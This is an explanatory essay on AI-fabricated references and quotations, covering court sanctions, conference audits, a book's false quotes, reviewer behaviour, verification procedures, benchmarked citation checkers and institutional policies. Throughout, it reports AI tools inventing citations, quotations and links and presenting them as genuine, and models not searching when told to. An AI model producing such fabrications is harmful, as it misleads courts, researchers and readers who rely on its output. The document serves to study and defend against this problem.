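ChatGPT appeared only in late 2022, so the earlier figure shows that reviewers were already letting invalid references through when people made nearly all of them. For example, sixteen papers in the collection cite a real 2020 paper on image recognition under the same wrong title, which may have come from the "cite" button on a conference website. Evidently, none of the sixteen papers' authors or reviewers compared that title with the paper itself.

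The increase was steeper at three conferences on language processing. Rao and colleagues cite an audit by Sakai and colleagues of 17,842 papers, which found hallucinated references in 0.28% of papers from 2024 and 2.59% of those from 2025. Estimates for other conferences vary with what researchers count. An analysis described by Nature found problems in 2–6% of papers at four conferences in 2025, but it counted references with reworded titles as problems.

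Editors make the same mistake in their own writing. The editors of a higher education journal published an editorial in which at least nine of the 31 references named a nonexistent article, the wrong journal or the wrong authors, according to Retraction Watch.

### A book that went to a fact-checker

On 12 May 2026, the American filmmaker and author Steven Rosenbaum published *The Future of Truth*, a book about how AI affects people's idea of truth. He had used ChatGPT and Claude for research. He says he marked in his notes which information came from AI and sent those claims to a fact-checker affiliated with the publisher. Within a week, The New York Times asked him about quotations that appeared to be false or misattributed, and he confirmed that AI tools had produced them.

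It isn't clear whether the false quotations reached the fact-checker and passed, or whether nobody had marked them as coming from AI. Kyle Orland of Ars Technica suggested that a checker might let them through because fact-checkers normally assume a writer has copied direct quotations word for word. A checker who makes that assumption will look for errors in the writer's claims and treat the quotations as evidence.

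Some errors were also small. A quotation from the journalism professor Meredith Broussard was real but came from an interview, not the book Rosenbaum named. A quotation from the philosopher Lee McIntyre contained several invented words, although McIntyre said it did not misrepresent his views. A checker who asked only whether McIntyre would agree with the quotation would have approved it.

The New York Times itself made a similar mistake when it presented an AI-generated summary of the Canadian politician Pierre Poilievre's views as a remark he had made, according to a correction quoted by Willison (2026).

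### The output looks right

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. It describes the Louisiana case well, since the lawyer told the court he had believed Claude's output was accurate, even after his clerk had shown him that some of it was wrong.

People often judge a reference by its appearance because that takes much less time than opening the source, but a correct format is little evidence that the source exists. In a 2025 Indiana case, a lawyer cited three nonexistent decisions in three briefs. According to Charlotin, he admitted trusting them because they seemed credible.

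Some details that readers find reassuring may even be signs of fabrication. In a 2023 study by Walters and Wilder, cited by Rao and colleagues, 18% of fabricated references included a link, compared with 5% of real ones. The fabricated references always named a real journal. The study tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the percentages may not apply to newer models, but a familiar journal and a link still don't prove that an article exists.

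An answer can also seem useful when its citations are poor. In another 2023 study that Rao and colleagues cite, Liu and colleagues tested four search engines that write answers. The cited pages fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences, yet the answers averaged 4.50 out of 5 for perceived usefulness. User satisfaction is therefore poor evidence of good citations, though the raters weren't necessarily fooled, since an unsupported answer may still be true and useful.

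A supplier's promises can encourage the same trust. In California, a lawyer whose filing cited one invented case and misdescribed two others said he had used Lexis+ AI, a specialist legal tool. He pointed out that its maker had advertised "hallucination-free legal citations".

Ignorance of the risk explains less than one might expect. Pfefferkorn notes in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* that AI fabrications have continued to appear in court filings despite court orders, professional guidance and training courses. According to the New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage*, a lawyer in the New York case *LeTennier* filed 23 fake citations, many of them after he had been alerted to the problem.

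### Most references are real

The same lawyer argued that 90% of his citations were accurate, which did not impress the court. A high share of accurate citations makes the inaccurate ones harder to find. If 90% of a long list is accurate, someone who checks five citations at random has a 59% chance of finding no errors.

Invalid references are even harder to catch in published papers. The papers that Xu and colleagues examined had an average of 39 references, and about nine in ten of those with any invalid references had only one. A reviewer who checked ten of 39 references at random would find a single invalid one only about a quarter of the time.

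Fabricated references are also so rare that checking seldom finds one. In the Lancet audit, about one reference in 24,000 was fabricated. If submissions resembled published papers, a reviewer who checked every reference in ten papers a year would find a fabrication about once every 28 years, even at the 2026 rate of one affected paper in 277. Submissions probably contain more fabrications than published papers, because reviewers and editors remove some before publication. But a reviewer who checks carefully for years and finds nothing has an understandable reason to stop.

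Searches can also miss real references. Xu and colleagues' software could not match 2,530 references, and when 16 people checked them by hand over about a month, more than half turned out to be valid. A busy reviewer who cannot find a paper may reasonably suspect that the search failed before suspecting the author.

Checking references is slow even when the list is short. The University of Michigan Library's *Fake It ‘Til You Make It* describes chemistry students who often spent more than an hour validating references and working AI output into their own writing. Lapses still occurred, even though the instructions told students to verify their bibliographies. Better models may not reduce the work. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* observes that newer models cite more cases per document and choose less familiar ones, which can take longer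 to verify.

### Somebody else has checked it

Several people may handle a document without any of them properly checking it. In *Garner v. Kadince*, a Utah case from 2025, an unlicensed law clerk cited a nonexistent decision from ChatGPT in a petition. Neither of the lawyers responsible reviewed the petition before filing it. In a Florida case the same month, one lawyer used an AI tool without verifying the result, and a second lawyer signed and filed the document without checking it. The judge fined them $1,000 and $500.

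A Mississippi judge used the word "rubberstamp" for local lawyers who lend their names to a filing in this way. She had found that both sides of a dispute had filed AI-assisted briefs that cited nonexistent cases.

Each person who handles a document can have a sensible reason to trust the others. The Utah court warned that judges have to rely on lawyers to check citations because judges can't look up every one themselves. The lawyers in that case trusted their clerk, who trusted ChatGPT. Peer review works the same way. In a survey by Xu and colleagues, 91.5% of researchers said that authors were primarily responsible for checking references, and 3.2% said that reviewers were.

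Adding a second reviewer can let more fabrications through if each reviewer relies on the other to catch them. As an invented example, suppose one careful person finds half of all fabrications. Two people working independently and just as carefully would together miss only 25%. But if each relies on the other and finds only 20%, together they miss 64%, compared with the 50% that one careful person would miss alone. The number of signatures on a document is therefore a poor measure of how thoroughly it was checked.

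### Do people check as often as they say?

Rao and colleagues describe a "verification gap" among researchers. They report that 87% say they always verify citations from AI, yet 42% copy reference entries without checking. Both figures come from a survey by Xu and colleagues, which had 94 valid responses. The findings are less damning in the original survey report than in Rao and colleagues' summary.

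Xu and colleagues report that 86.7% of people said they verified references. That figure would match 65 of the 75 respondents who used AI tools, and it probably comes from a question about whether they look up an AI-supplied reference that appears perfect. Of all 94 respondents, 39 (41.5%) said they had at some time copied a reference entry from the internet without checking its contents.

The two answers are compatible, because a researcher may look up every reference a chatbot suggests and still have copied an entry from Google Scholar without reading it. Xu and colleagues included a test for contradictions, and excluded three people who said both that they often copied entries unchecked and that they meticulously verified every field. They also warn that people may exaggerate their diligence. That seems likely, but comparing these two percentages doesn't show by how much.

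Of the 30 respondents who had reviewed papers, 23 said they did not thoroughly check references, and 24 had never suspected a fake one in a submission. With only 30 reviewers, the true share who don't check thoroughly could be from about 60% to 90%. Yet 31 of the 75 AI users said they came across invented references "often" or "very often" when using chatbots. Researchers seem to expect fabrications from a chatbot but not from a colleague who may have used one.

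Xu and colleagues also write that participants who used AI inserted invalid citations at significantly higher rates. The survey can't support this because it covered participants' habits and opinions, not their manuscripts.

A court can sometimes test a lawyer's claim that he checked his citations. In the California case *Schlichter v. Kennedy*, a lawyer cited four real case names with false volume and page numbers and blamed a breakdown in his checking process. The judges did not believe that he had checked. They reasoned that a search by volume and page would have shown that no such cases existed, and a search by name would have led to real cases that didn't support his argument. They fined him $1,750. The lawyer still maintains that he reviewed the cases and that only the numbers were wrong, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's "Repeated Claims That the Spurious Citations Resulted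 from Clerical Errors"*.

### Who does catch them

People who catch fabrications often have a reason to open the source. In *Garner v. Kadince*, the opposing side showed that the cited decision existed only in ChatGPT's output. An opponent in court needs to read a cited case to answer it, and benefits if the case turns out to be fake, while a peer reviewer usually gains nothing by opening a given reference.

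People also catch fabrications more easily when they know the source well. An Israeli judge read a request that appeared to quote one of her own judgments, and found that the judgment neither contained the words nor dealt with the legal question. The journalist Kara Swisher and the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett could say at once that the quotations in Rosenbaum's book did not represent them. Asking the person quoted, when possible, is a strong check on an important quotation.

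These examples suggest giving reviewers a task they can complete only with the source open, such as copying out the sentence that supports a claim. Xu and colleagues recommend giving each reviewer a short summary of which references look risky. Both ideas are plausible, but the cases, audits and survey described here don't test either.

They also can't show how much automation bias, fatigue or reliance on colleagues contributes to the errors. Lawyers facing a fine have good reason to say they trusted a machine, because that sounds better than admitting they didn't check. This evidence doesn't give a detection rate either. Charlotin's database records fabrications that somebody caught, while the audits of published papers record those that reviewers missed, and calculating a detection rate requires counts of both for the same set of documents.

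To measure how often reviewers miss fabrications, researchers could plant a known number of false references in a set of documents, give the documents to groups of reviewers with different instructions, and count how many each group found. They could tell some reviewers that a colleague would check the document next, and vary the share of false references from one in ten to one in a hundred. They would also need to count how many real references each group rejected, because a reviewer who rejects every reference will catch every fabrication.

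## How can a verification step be built around the pattern?

Fabricated details usually look right, so a reviewer who checks only what looks wrong will miss many of them. It is safer to treat every specific detail as unconfirmed until someone has found it in a source the model did not write. A procedure based on this rule has six steps.

1. List every checkable detail, including names, numbers, dates, quotations, references and links.
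2. Look for each cited item in a source that the model did not write.
3. Compare the whole record with that source, not only the title.
4. Find the passage that should support the claim, and compare the two.
5. Send anything still unresolved to a person.
6. After any correction, check again.

### What each step is for

Suppose a draft says that a trial of 412 patients in 2021 halved the length of hospital stays, and cites a paper with a title, four authors, a journal and a DOI. Searching for the title checks only one of the ten details in the sentence and its reference.

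Claim-checking software also starts with a list. FActScore, a method from 2023, splits a text into short claims that each state one fact and calculates the share that a source supports. *VeriFastScore* (2025) cites reports that splitting can fail on vague claims and on claims that depend on an earlier sentence. Each item on the list should therefore make sense alone, for example "the 2021 trial had 412 patients" instead of "it had 412 patients".

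Extracting references from a PDF introduces errors. In *The 17% Gap*, İlter (2026) ran a checking program on 5,514 citations from 50 survey papers about AI, and it classed 939 of them as "phantoms" that matched no real publication. İlter attributes 737 of these to the software garbling text as it read the PDFs. Only 48, or less than 1% of all citations, bore almost no resemblance to a real paper. These categories rest on similarity scores and are approximate, but it is better to check the author's original reference file, if available, than the PDF.

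The existence check needs an outside source because a model can invent the evidence as easily as the citation, as the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* found. One database is not enough. When Topaz and colleagues accepted only PubMed identifiers as proof, the share of the same references that counted as verifiable fell from 30.9% to 18.0%. Naser had a language model search the web for 75 citations that had not been matched in three databases, and it classified eight as real. "Not found" should be a separate result from "wrong", and it should lead to another search.

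Comparing a reference's whole record catches false details attached to real papers. In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) tested checkers on genuine references and 14 kinds of false ones. A program that only tested whether the DOI worked caught 22% of the false references. Language models had most trouble with real papers given another paper's authors, and with titles that differed from a real one by a word or two. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) describes a tool that relies mainly on author names, because invented references tend to have plausible titles but authors who match no real paper. It reports that the tool missed only a few invented references, which happened to resemble one real paper in both title and authors.

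A real reference can also produce a mismatch, because a preprint and its published version can have different years, and databases contain mistakes. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) examined references in computing education research and found that most of the suspicious ones were database mismatches, valid variants or ordinary slips, although 30 were hallucinated. The checker should record which field differs, so whoever makes the decision can tell a wrong year from a nonexistent paper.

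All ten details in the hospital example could be correct except the word "halved". The paper might exist, with the right authors and 412 patients, but report that stays fell by a tenth. Only the support check would find this error. The reviewer should copy the relevant sentence next to the claim and compare the numbers, the group of people and any quoted words. A search result's excerpt may not be enough. *ElementCheck* (2026) describes a recent claim checker, FaStFact, that retrieves longer passages from each document because excerpts can leave out the evidence.

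A person then has to judge whatever the searches left unresolved. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) did this cautiously. They searched using any link, identifier, page numbers or venue in the reference, and then by title. They called a reference hallucinated only if no such paper turned up, or if at least two key details of the closest one, such as title and authors, matched no reliable source. This rule lets some false references through to avoid accusing careful authors. An editor who only has to decide whether to print a detail can be stricter and leave out anything unconfirmed.

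Corrections need checking because a model can replace one invention with another. The small model kept proposing the same bad links to Rao and colleagues even though it had a working link checker. The safest correction is to copy the detail from the source. If a model rewrites the passage instead, software that compares the two versions will show which details are new, and those need to go through the procedure from the start. The unchanged details also need rechecking, because a reworded sentence may no longer match its source.

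### Ways of checking

| Method | What it compares the detail with | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Database lookup | A record made independently of the model | Real sources that don't support the claim |
| A second model | What another model has learned | Errors that both models make |
| The same model, asked again | What the same model has learned | Errors that it repeats |
| Claim-by-claim search | Web pages or other documents | False claims that also appear online, and evidence that the search didn't find |

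Chain-of-Verification, a method from 2023, is the best-known way to have a model check its own answer. The model drafts an answer, writes questions about the facts in it, answers those questions without seeing the draft, and then revises the draft. This can remove an error that the model wouldn't make twice, but it adds no outside evidence.

Searching the web for each claim does add evidence. In SAFE, from 2024, a language model splits a long answer into single facts, runs web searches for each and judges whether the results support it. Running several searches for every fact is slow, and newer methods try to reduce the work. VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, leaving out opinions and advice. VeriFastScore trains a small model to extract and judge all the claims in roughly one pass, once it has the evidence. Its scores correlate strongly with VeriScore's, according to *ElementCheck*,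 but this doesn't establish accuracy, since the two could share mistakes.

FaStFact saves time by using the model's confidence to skip some searches. This is sensible for well-known facts, but it may also skip claims the model has confidently made up, so anyone using this shortcut should still search for a few of the skipped claims.

A checking system should run the lookup itself and keep the result, rather than tell a general chatbot to search. *CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found that leading models did not reliably search even when instructed to, and that it was often unclear where their evidence came from.

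### Catches and false alarms

In a hypothetical list of 200 references, 20 are invented. An automated checker catches 95% of the invented ones and wrongly flags 5% of the real ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| Real | 9 | 171 | 180 |
| Total | 28 | 172 | 200 |

About a third of the flags are false alarms, even though the checker wrongly flags only 5% of real references, because the list has nine times as many real references as invented ones. One of the 172 references that passed is also invented. The check doesn't measure how many of the real papers the text misdescribes.

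Some published checkers do about this well, and others produce far more false alarms. The last column applies each checker's measured rates to the same list of 200.

| Checker | Tested by | False references caught | Real references wrongly flagged | Flags on the list: invented + real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOI lookup alone | Kim, Brendel and Reizinger | 22% | 4% | 4 + 8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no lookup | Kim, Brendel and Reizinger | 48% | 5% | 10 + 9 |
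| Claude Sonnet 4.6, no lookup | Kim, Brendel and Reizinger | 92% | 16% | 18 + 29 |
| GPT-5.1, no lookup | Kim, Brendel and Reizinger | 84% | 41% | 17 + 74 |
| GPT-5.1 with three databases | Kim, Brendel and Reizinger | 97% | 48% | 19 + 86 |
| Lookup program, then Sonnet 4.6 | Kim, Brendel and Reizinger | 99% | 4% | 20 + 7 |
| GPTZero | Shi and colleagues | 72% | 47% | 14 + 85 |
| CiteAudit's own system | Shi and colleagues | 95% | 5% | 19 + 9 |

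The two best results come from people testing their own systems. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger developed their lookup program alongside the test and describe its scores as an upper bound. The two tests also used different references, so small differences between their rows mean little.

Results from an outside test were worse. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tried five free tools on 104 hand-checked references, 33 of which had problems. Each tool caught 18 to 32 of the 33 but wrongly flagged 20 to 53 of the 71 good ones. RefChecker caught the most problems, 32, but also flagged 36 good references. HalluCiteChecker had the fewest false alarms, 20, but missed 15 problems. The sample is small, and 26 of the 33 problems came from a single document. Even so, a reviewer using any of these tools would have had to look up at least 20 good references by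 hand.

Giving GPT-5.1 access to three databases helped it catch a larger share of fabricated references but did not reduce its false alarms. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger explain that the model tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no record of it, although real papers are routinely missing from one of the three. They recommend flagging a reference only when several databases lack it or when a record contradicts it.

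In outline, their two-stage system starts with a program that looks up every reference and labels it verified, hallucinated or uncertain. Only the uncertain ones go to a language model, which can do up to five more lookups. In the version shown in the table, the system flags any reference that neither stage can settle. This is a good design even if the published figures overstate its performance, because the language model cannot reject a reference that the program has already verified.

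A checker's false-alarm rate can vary widely between settings. In Shi and colleagues' artificial test, GPT-5.2 flagged none of 3,586 real references, but in their test with references from real manuscripts, it flagged 48% of 2,889. Claude Sonnet 4.5's false-alarm rate fell from 94% in the first test to 26% in the second. GPTZero caught 72% of the false references in both tests, which the researchers argue shows that the artificial test is realistic, but its false-alarm rate rose from 17% to 47%.

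In Kim, Brendel and Reizinger's experiments, changing the wording of the instructions shifted a model's false-alarm rate by 10 to 37 percentage points. GPT-5.1's false-alarm rate also rose from 41% to 76% when the references were papers from 2024 and 2025, many of which it probably had not seen in training.

A team also has to decide what it wants flagged. Flagging a real paper cited with the wrong venue is useful to someone correcting a bibliography, but it is a false alarm for someone looking for invented papers. When Kim, Brendel and Reizinger counted flags on real papers with incorrect details as false alarms, the lookup program alone did better than the two-stage system.

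### When two checks make the same mistake

Two reviewers who each miss 20% of invented references will together miss 4% if their errors are independent, because the second will miss 20% of what the first missed. But if they find the same references difficult, the second may miss everything the first did, and together they would still miss 20%. With 20 invented references, an average of four would then get through instead of 0.8.

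The pair's miss rate is the first reviewer's miss rate times the share of those misses that the second reviewer also makes. If the first reviewer misses 20% and the second misses half of those, the pair misses 10%. The second reviewer must see everything, not only what the first one flagged. In the earlier example, a person who looks only at the 28 flagged references can clear the nine real ones but won't see the fabricated one that the checker missed.

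Language models are often not independent reviewers of each other's work. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. Agreement was higher when the models came from the same company, and also when both were accurate, even if different companies had made them. A stronger second model will therefore miss less, but a larger share of its remaining errors may match the first model's.

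When the researchers used one model's answers to grade other models, the less accurate ones scored too high, because the grading model counted their errors as correct whenever it had made the same ones.

Adding models does not necessarily help. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, but the correct answer didn't always win the vote.

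This seems to contradict Naser's finding that a title is usually real if several models give it. The results probably differ because a multiple-choice question has only a few wrong options, some of them tempting, while the number of possible false titles is almost unlimited. Two models that each invent a paper will rarely invent the same one. But if a user shows both models an invented reference and asks whether it is real, there is only one wrong answer, so two models that are both wrong will agree. It is better to ask the second model to find the paper's record and give a link that someone can open.

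A different model seems to add more than a new conversation with the same one. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) compared the errors that models reported when reviewing the same material. Two sessions with the same model shared 52–62% of their findings, while sessions with different models shared 37–46%. Changing what the model could see made no clear difference. However, overlap also falls if one model reports fewer errors, so this comparison doesn't prove that different models miss different errors.

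Teams can test their own setup more directly. *Verification Mirage* (2026), a study of medical image questions, shows each model answers already known to be wrong and measures whether the model accepts its own more often than other models', after allowing for how lenient each model is in general. A model that does this is a bad choice for checking its own work.

### What to check first

If there isn't time to check everything at once, a reviewer can use risk signs and uncertainty signals to decide what to check first. An exact identifier for a paper on an obscure subject should be checked before the name of a capital city, and a detail that changes when the model answers again before one that stays the same. The order should also depend on how much harm an error could do, so the dose in a medical leaflet should be checked first, however confident the model is.

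Naser estimates that his text-only classifier could reduce the number of database lookups by 40–60%. But when it was tested on citations from a model left out of its training data, its AUROC ranged from 0.92 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.67 for Kimi K2.5, so a team would have to test it on the model they use.

Models invent more references when asked for recent work, but models acting as checkers also wrongly reject real references more often when they are recent. A recent date is therefore a good reason to look up a reference early, but not to reject it. The publisher's site may be the best place to look, because databases can take time to add new papers.

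Risk signs only set the order of checking, and items at the bottom of the list can still be wrong. Someone should therefore check a random sample of the items rated safe.

In the example of 200 references, a random sample of 30 from the 172 unflagged ones would have only about a 17% chance of including the one invented reference. The sample is more useful for estimating how many errors the system lets through, which a team can't do if it never checks unflagged references. If a random sample of 30 contains no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 10%. If 300 items from many similar lists contain none, the rate is probably no higher than about 1%.

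The sampled items need the whole procedure, including the support check. If 20 of the 172 unflagged references are real papers that the text misdescribes, the automated checker can't detect any of them, but a sample of 30 would contain three or four on average and almost certainly at least one. Finding one is a reason to extend the support check to the rest of the list.

### Planting errors

A reviewer who reports no fabrications may have checked carefully and found none, or may not have checked. One way to tell the difference is to plant a known number of false details, then count how many the reviewer finds and how many correct details the reviewer rejects.

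Suppose a reviewer finds 40 of 50 planted errors and 16 fabrications that nobody planted. The reviewer's catch rate is about 80%. If unplanted fabrications are as easy to find as planted errors, there were about 20 in total, and four are still in the text. Smaller tests give much less certain estimates. Finding eight out of ten is also 80%, but the true rate could be from about 44% to 97%, compared with 66% to 90% for 40 out of 50.

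The estimate depends on planting realistic errors, because almost any reviewer would catch an obviously invented journal. Whoever plants the errors can use the types that proved difficult in *HALLMARK*: a real paper listed with another paper's authors, a title with one word changed, or a working DOI that belongs to a different article. To test the support check, they can change a figure in a claim or a few words in a quotation.

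Planted errors may also help reviewers stay alert by giving them errors to find more often, but the checker studies described here didn't measure alertness. Reviewers should know that the organisation sometimes plants errors, though not where. Somebody must remove every planted error before the document goes out, because a planted reference that gets published is a fabrication too.

The same test is worth repeating on automated checkers, because the model behind a service can change without the user doing anything. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger ran Claude Opus 4.7 twice on the same references, and it wrongly flagged 7% of the real ones in May 2026 and 15% in September 2026.

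### When checking costs more than it saves

False alarms take up much of a reviewer's time. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger consider it realistic that 2% of a conference's references are hallucinated. The table uses that share and their measured rates, and assumes a person needs ten minutes to settle each flag.

| Checker | References to look up per invention found | Time per invention found |
|---|---|---|
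| None, with a person looking up every reference | 50 | 8 hours 20 minutes |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, no lookup | 39 | 6 hours 30 minutes |
| GPT-5.1 with three databases | 25 | 4 hours 10 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, no lookup | 10 | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| Lookup program, then Sonnet 4.6 | 3 | 30 minutes |

DeepSeek-V3.2 catches 91% of false references but also flags 70% of real ones, so it saves little work. Some small models that anyone can run for almost nothing flagged more than 95% of all references, so reviewers would still have to look up nearly the whole list.

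The support check usually takes longer because it applies to real references as well. In the example with 200 references, settling 28 flags at ten minutes each takes less than five hours. Opening the 180 real papers and finding the right passage in each takes 30 hours at the same rate. A writer who had worked from those papers would already have read the passages.

Using AI saves time only if drafting, checking and correcting together take less time than doing the work without it. In another invented example, a literature review would take 40 hours by hand. With AI, the draft takes four hours and the checks take 35. That saves one hour, unless corrections take an hour or more. The comparison should also include the harm from errors that the checks miss and from errors that people make without AI. Someone who skips the support check will appear to save 30 hours, but the review will be less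 reliable.

Asking a model and then checking its answer saves work when the right answer is hard to find but easy to confirm. A chatbot may take seconds to identify a half-remembered court case, and the user can confirm it by reading one page of the decision. Little work is saved when confirming the answer means repeating the search. If a model's output includes the claim that no earlier study has tested a drug in children, finding one such study would disprove it, but confirming it requires a full literature search.

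Writers can reduce the amount of checking by asking the model for less. Each unnecessary reference, date or quotation is one more thing to check, and a model told to supply 20 references may invent some to reach that number. Copying bibliographic details from a database also removes most of the work of comparing records, which leaves more time for reading the passages.

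## Who must check, and at what stage?

Courts, scientific conferences and Wikipedia all hold people responsible for the references they submit. They differ in whether anyone else checks for invented references, when that check happens, and who bears the consequences if one gets through.

### Courts rely on the person who files

The leading English ruling is the High Court's *Ayinde v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025), which dealt with two cases in which lawyers had cited invented authorities. A lawyer who uses AI for legal research must check the results against authoritative sources, such as the National Archives' database of judgments, before using them to advise a client or argue a case. The duty also covers lawyers who rely on somebody else's research. The court told managing partners and heads of barristers' chambers to make sure their colleagues comply, and warned that in future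 cases it would ask whether they had done so.

In one of the two cases, a junior barrister cited five nonexistent decisions in a housing claim against a council. The council's solicitor searched for them, brought in another lawyer and wrote twice to the law centre that had hired the barrister. A judge ordered the barrister and the law centre to pay the council £2,000 each. English courts can also throw out a case, refer a lawyer to a regulator or, in the worst cases, start contempt proceedings or involve the police.

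English lawyers don't normally have to declare that they used AI. Under guidance issued to judges in October 2025, lawyers have no reason to mention responsible use, although a judge may ask them to confirm that they verified their citations. The guidance appears in *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026), an interim report by the Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil procedure. The Council's final report, published on 29 October 2026, recommends no AI declaration for lawyers' written arguments, according to Gowling WLG's *AI In Court* (2026). It does recommend declarations for witness statements and expert reports. It also recommends that the rules require a named lawyer to take responsibility for each document, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Civil Justice Council Publishes Final Report On Use Of AI* (2026). The committee that writes the rules still has to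 consider these proposals.

Some courts require more, and the Civil Justice Council describes three examples. In the Northern District of Texas, anyone who uses generative AI to prepare a brief must disclose it on the first page. Magistrate Judge José Arteaga in Pennsylvania requires people who file AI-assisted documents in his cases to name the tool, identify the generated passages and certify that they have verified every citation. New South Wales, Australia, requires authors of AI-assisted written submissions to verify that every citation exists, is accurate and is relevant. The Texas disclosure alerts the judge to be careful, but nobody has to state that they checked, so the other two rules are more useful against fabrication.

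### Conferences and arXiv

ACL, a leading conference on language processing, caught invented references at two stages in 2026. Reviewers found some in submitted papers, which the organisers rejected. Later, software searched the final versions of accepted papers, and senior organisers examined every reference it flagged. They confirmed nonexistent references in more than 100 papers, all of which ACL rejected. Its policy applies whether a person or a language model invented the reference. The authors can resubmit through the normal process, but reviewers had already spent time on papers that the conference then didn't publish.

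The machine learning conference ICLR treats invented references as a breach of its Code of Ethics and rejects papers that contain them. Authors must also disclose their use of language models.

arXiv is a website where many researchers post papers before peer review. On 14 May 2026, Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, announced a one-year ban for authors who submit unchecked AI output, according to GPTZero, a company that sells detection tools. The ban requires "incontrovertible evidence", such as a nonexistent reference or a leftover note from the model telling the author to fill in the real numbers, as CERN Courier (2026) reports. After the ban, arXiv will accept the author's papers only if a peer-reviewed venue has accepted them first. Tay notes that Dietterich set out the policy in a thread on X, not on a formal arXiv page.

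### Wikipedia deletes first

Much of Wikipedia's text goes online before anyone but its author has checked it, and deleting an article normally requires a seven-day discussion. Since August 2025, a rule called G15 has let administrators of the English Wikipedia skip that discussion for articles that a language model wrote and no human reviewed. One sign of such an article is a phrase addressed to the model's user, such as "Here is your article about…", according to heise online's *Wikipedia responds to AI flood with new rapid deletion policy*. Another is a nonexistent reference, according to *How Wikipedia is fighting AI slop content*.

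In March 2026, the English Wikipedia also banned the use of language models to write or rewrite articles, with a few exceptions. Under its page on presumptive removal of AI-generated content, editors can undo changes by someone with a history of such use without reviewing them. Anyone who wants the text restored, rather than the editors who doubt it, may first have to check that the sources are reliable and support it.

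Wikipedia editors quoted in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles* argue that people can now generate bogus content quickly, so Wikipedia needs a way to delete it just as quickly. The policy will probably remove some accurate text too, but unlike a court or a conference, Wikipedia can easily restore it.

| Institution | Who checks, and when | What they check | If the check fails | Who bears the cost |
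|---|---|---|---|---|
| English courts | The lawyer, before filing; opponents and judges may check afterwards | That authorities exist and support the argument | Costs order, referral to a regulator or, rarely, contempt proceedings | The lawyer, but also the opponent and the court |
| Judge Arteaga's cases | Whoever files, before filing | Every citation to the law or the case record | A fine, referral to the state bar or another penalty | Whoever files, including people without lawyers |
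| ACL 2026 | Authors before submission, reviewers during review, then software and organisers before publication | That references exist | Rejection, even after acceptance | Authors, reviewers and organisers |
| ICLR 2026 | Authors, before submission; organisers afterwards | False claims, including invented references | Rejection | Authors and organisers |
| arXiv | Authors, before submission; arXiv acts on clear evidence afterwards | Signs of unchecked AI output | One-year ban, then peer review before posting | Authors |
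| Wikipedia | Volunteers, usually after the text is online | Clear signs that nobody reviewed AI text | Fast deletion | Volunteers, and anyone who wants the text restored |

### Asking the author to certify

The author can usually do the checking with the least effort, because someone who has worked from a source can find the relevant passage again in seconds. A certificate reminds the author to check and makes it harder to claim ignorance of the duty later.

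The obvious objection is that people sign things without reading them. The barrister in *Ayinde* had already signed the document containing the five invented cases. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026), from ICML, another machine learning conference, reports that 398 reviewers broke rules on using language models even though they had expressly agreed to follow them. Because these reviewers were also authors, ICML rejected the 497 papers connected with them, about 2% of all submissions. The rules concerned the writing of reviews, not references, but there is no obvious reason people would take a promise about references more seriously. The agreement may still have been useful, because it made the penalty easier to justify.

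Another problem with declarations of AI use is that authors may not know they used it. The barrister denied using AI tools for her research but later said that she might have relied on AI summaries in search results without realising what they were. The High Court had no evidence that the invented cases came from such summaries, but an honest person could make that mistake. The Civil Justice Council also expects that, as AI becomes part of ordinary legal software, it will become difficult to tell when and how lawyers have used it. The Council worries that declarations would raise more questions for courts and cause delays.

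A certificate is better if it confirms that the references were checked and the author has to attach proof. In the tax case *Elden*, according to Mondaq's *AI In The Courtroom*, a tribunal ordered a party to attach the full judgment for every case cited in its next written argument, quote the judgments directly, and confirm in the signed statement of truth that each reference had been checked. Anyone citing an invented case would then have to invent the judgment too, as the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* did. The attachments also save the opponent and the judge from searching for the cases. The drawback is a longer document and more work for people whose citations were already correct.

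### Screening every submission

Screening can catch an invented reference whether the author is careless, dishonest or mistaken. But it doesn't treat all authors alike, because databases cover some subjects better than others. Software can flag a real book, thesis or article in a small journal because no database lists it.

Even a low rate of false flags adds up over a reference list. If software wrongly flags 1% of real references, and its mistakes are independent, a paper with 40 real references has a 33% chance of at least one false flag. At 5%, roughly the rate of the better checkers, the chance is 87%. A conference that automatically rejected every flagged paper would reject many papers by honest authors.

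ACL had people confirm each flag, which is the right reply to this objection, although its statement doesn't include the number of false flags they found. A conference can also ask the author for a copy of the missing source before deciding, and an honest author can usually supply one in a few minutes. NeurIPS, also a machine learning conference, did something similar in 2026 when it screened one category of papers for AI-written text. It rejected 178 submissions outright but let the authors show, for another 123, that people had contributed substantially to the work.

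Wikipedia accepts that fast deletion will miss much AI text. Its editors can use G15, the fast-deletion rule, only for the most objective signs, and Wikipedia's page on signs of AI writing warns them not to rely on AI detectors alone.

Matthew Lee, a barrister who tracks false citations in British cases, doubts that current technical measures can deal with distorted summaries of real judgments or with real articles that cite an invented case. In *AI Hallucinations and the Discipline of Legal Authority*, he welcomes tools that speed up checking but does not see them as a complete solution. An author whose paper has passed a screen may also feel less need to open the sources.

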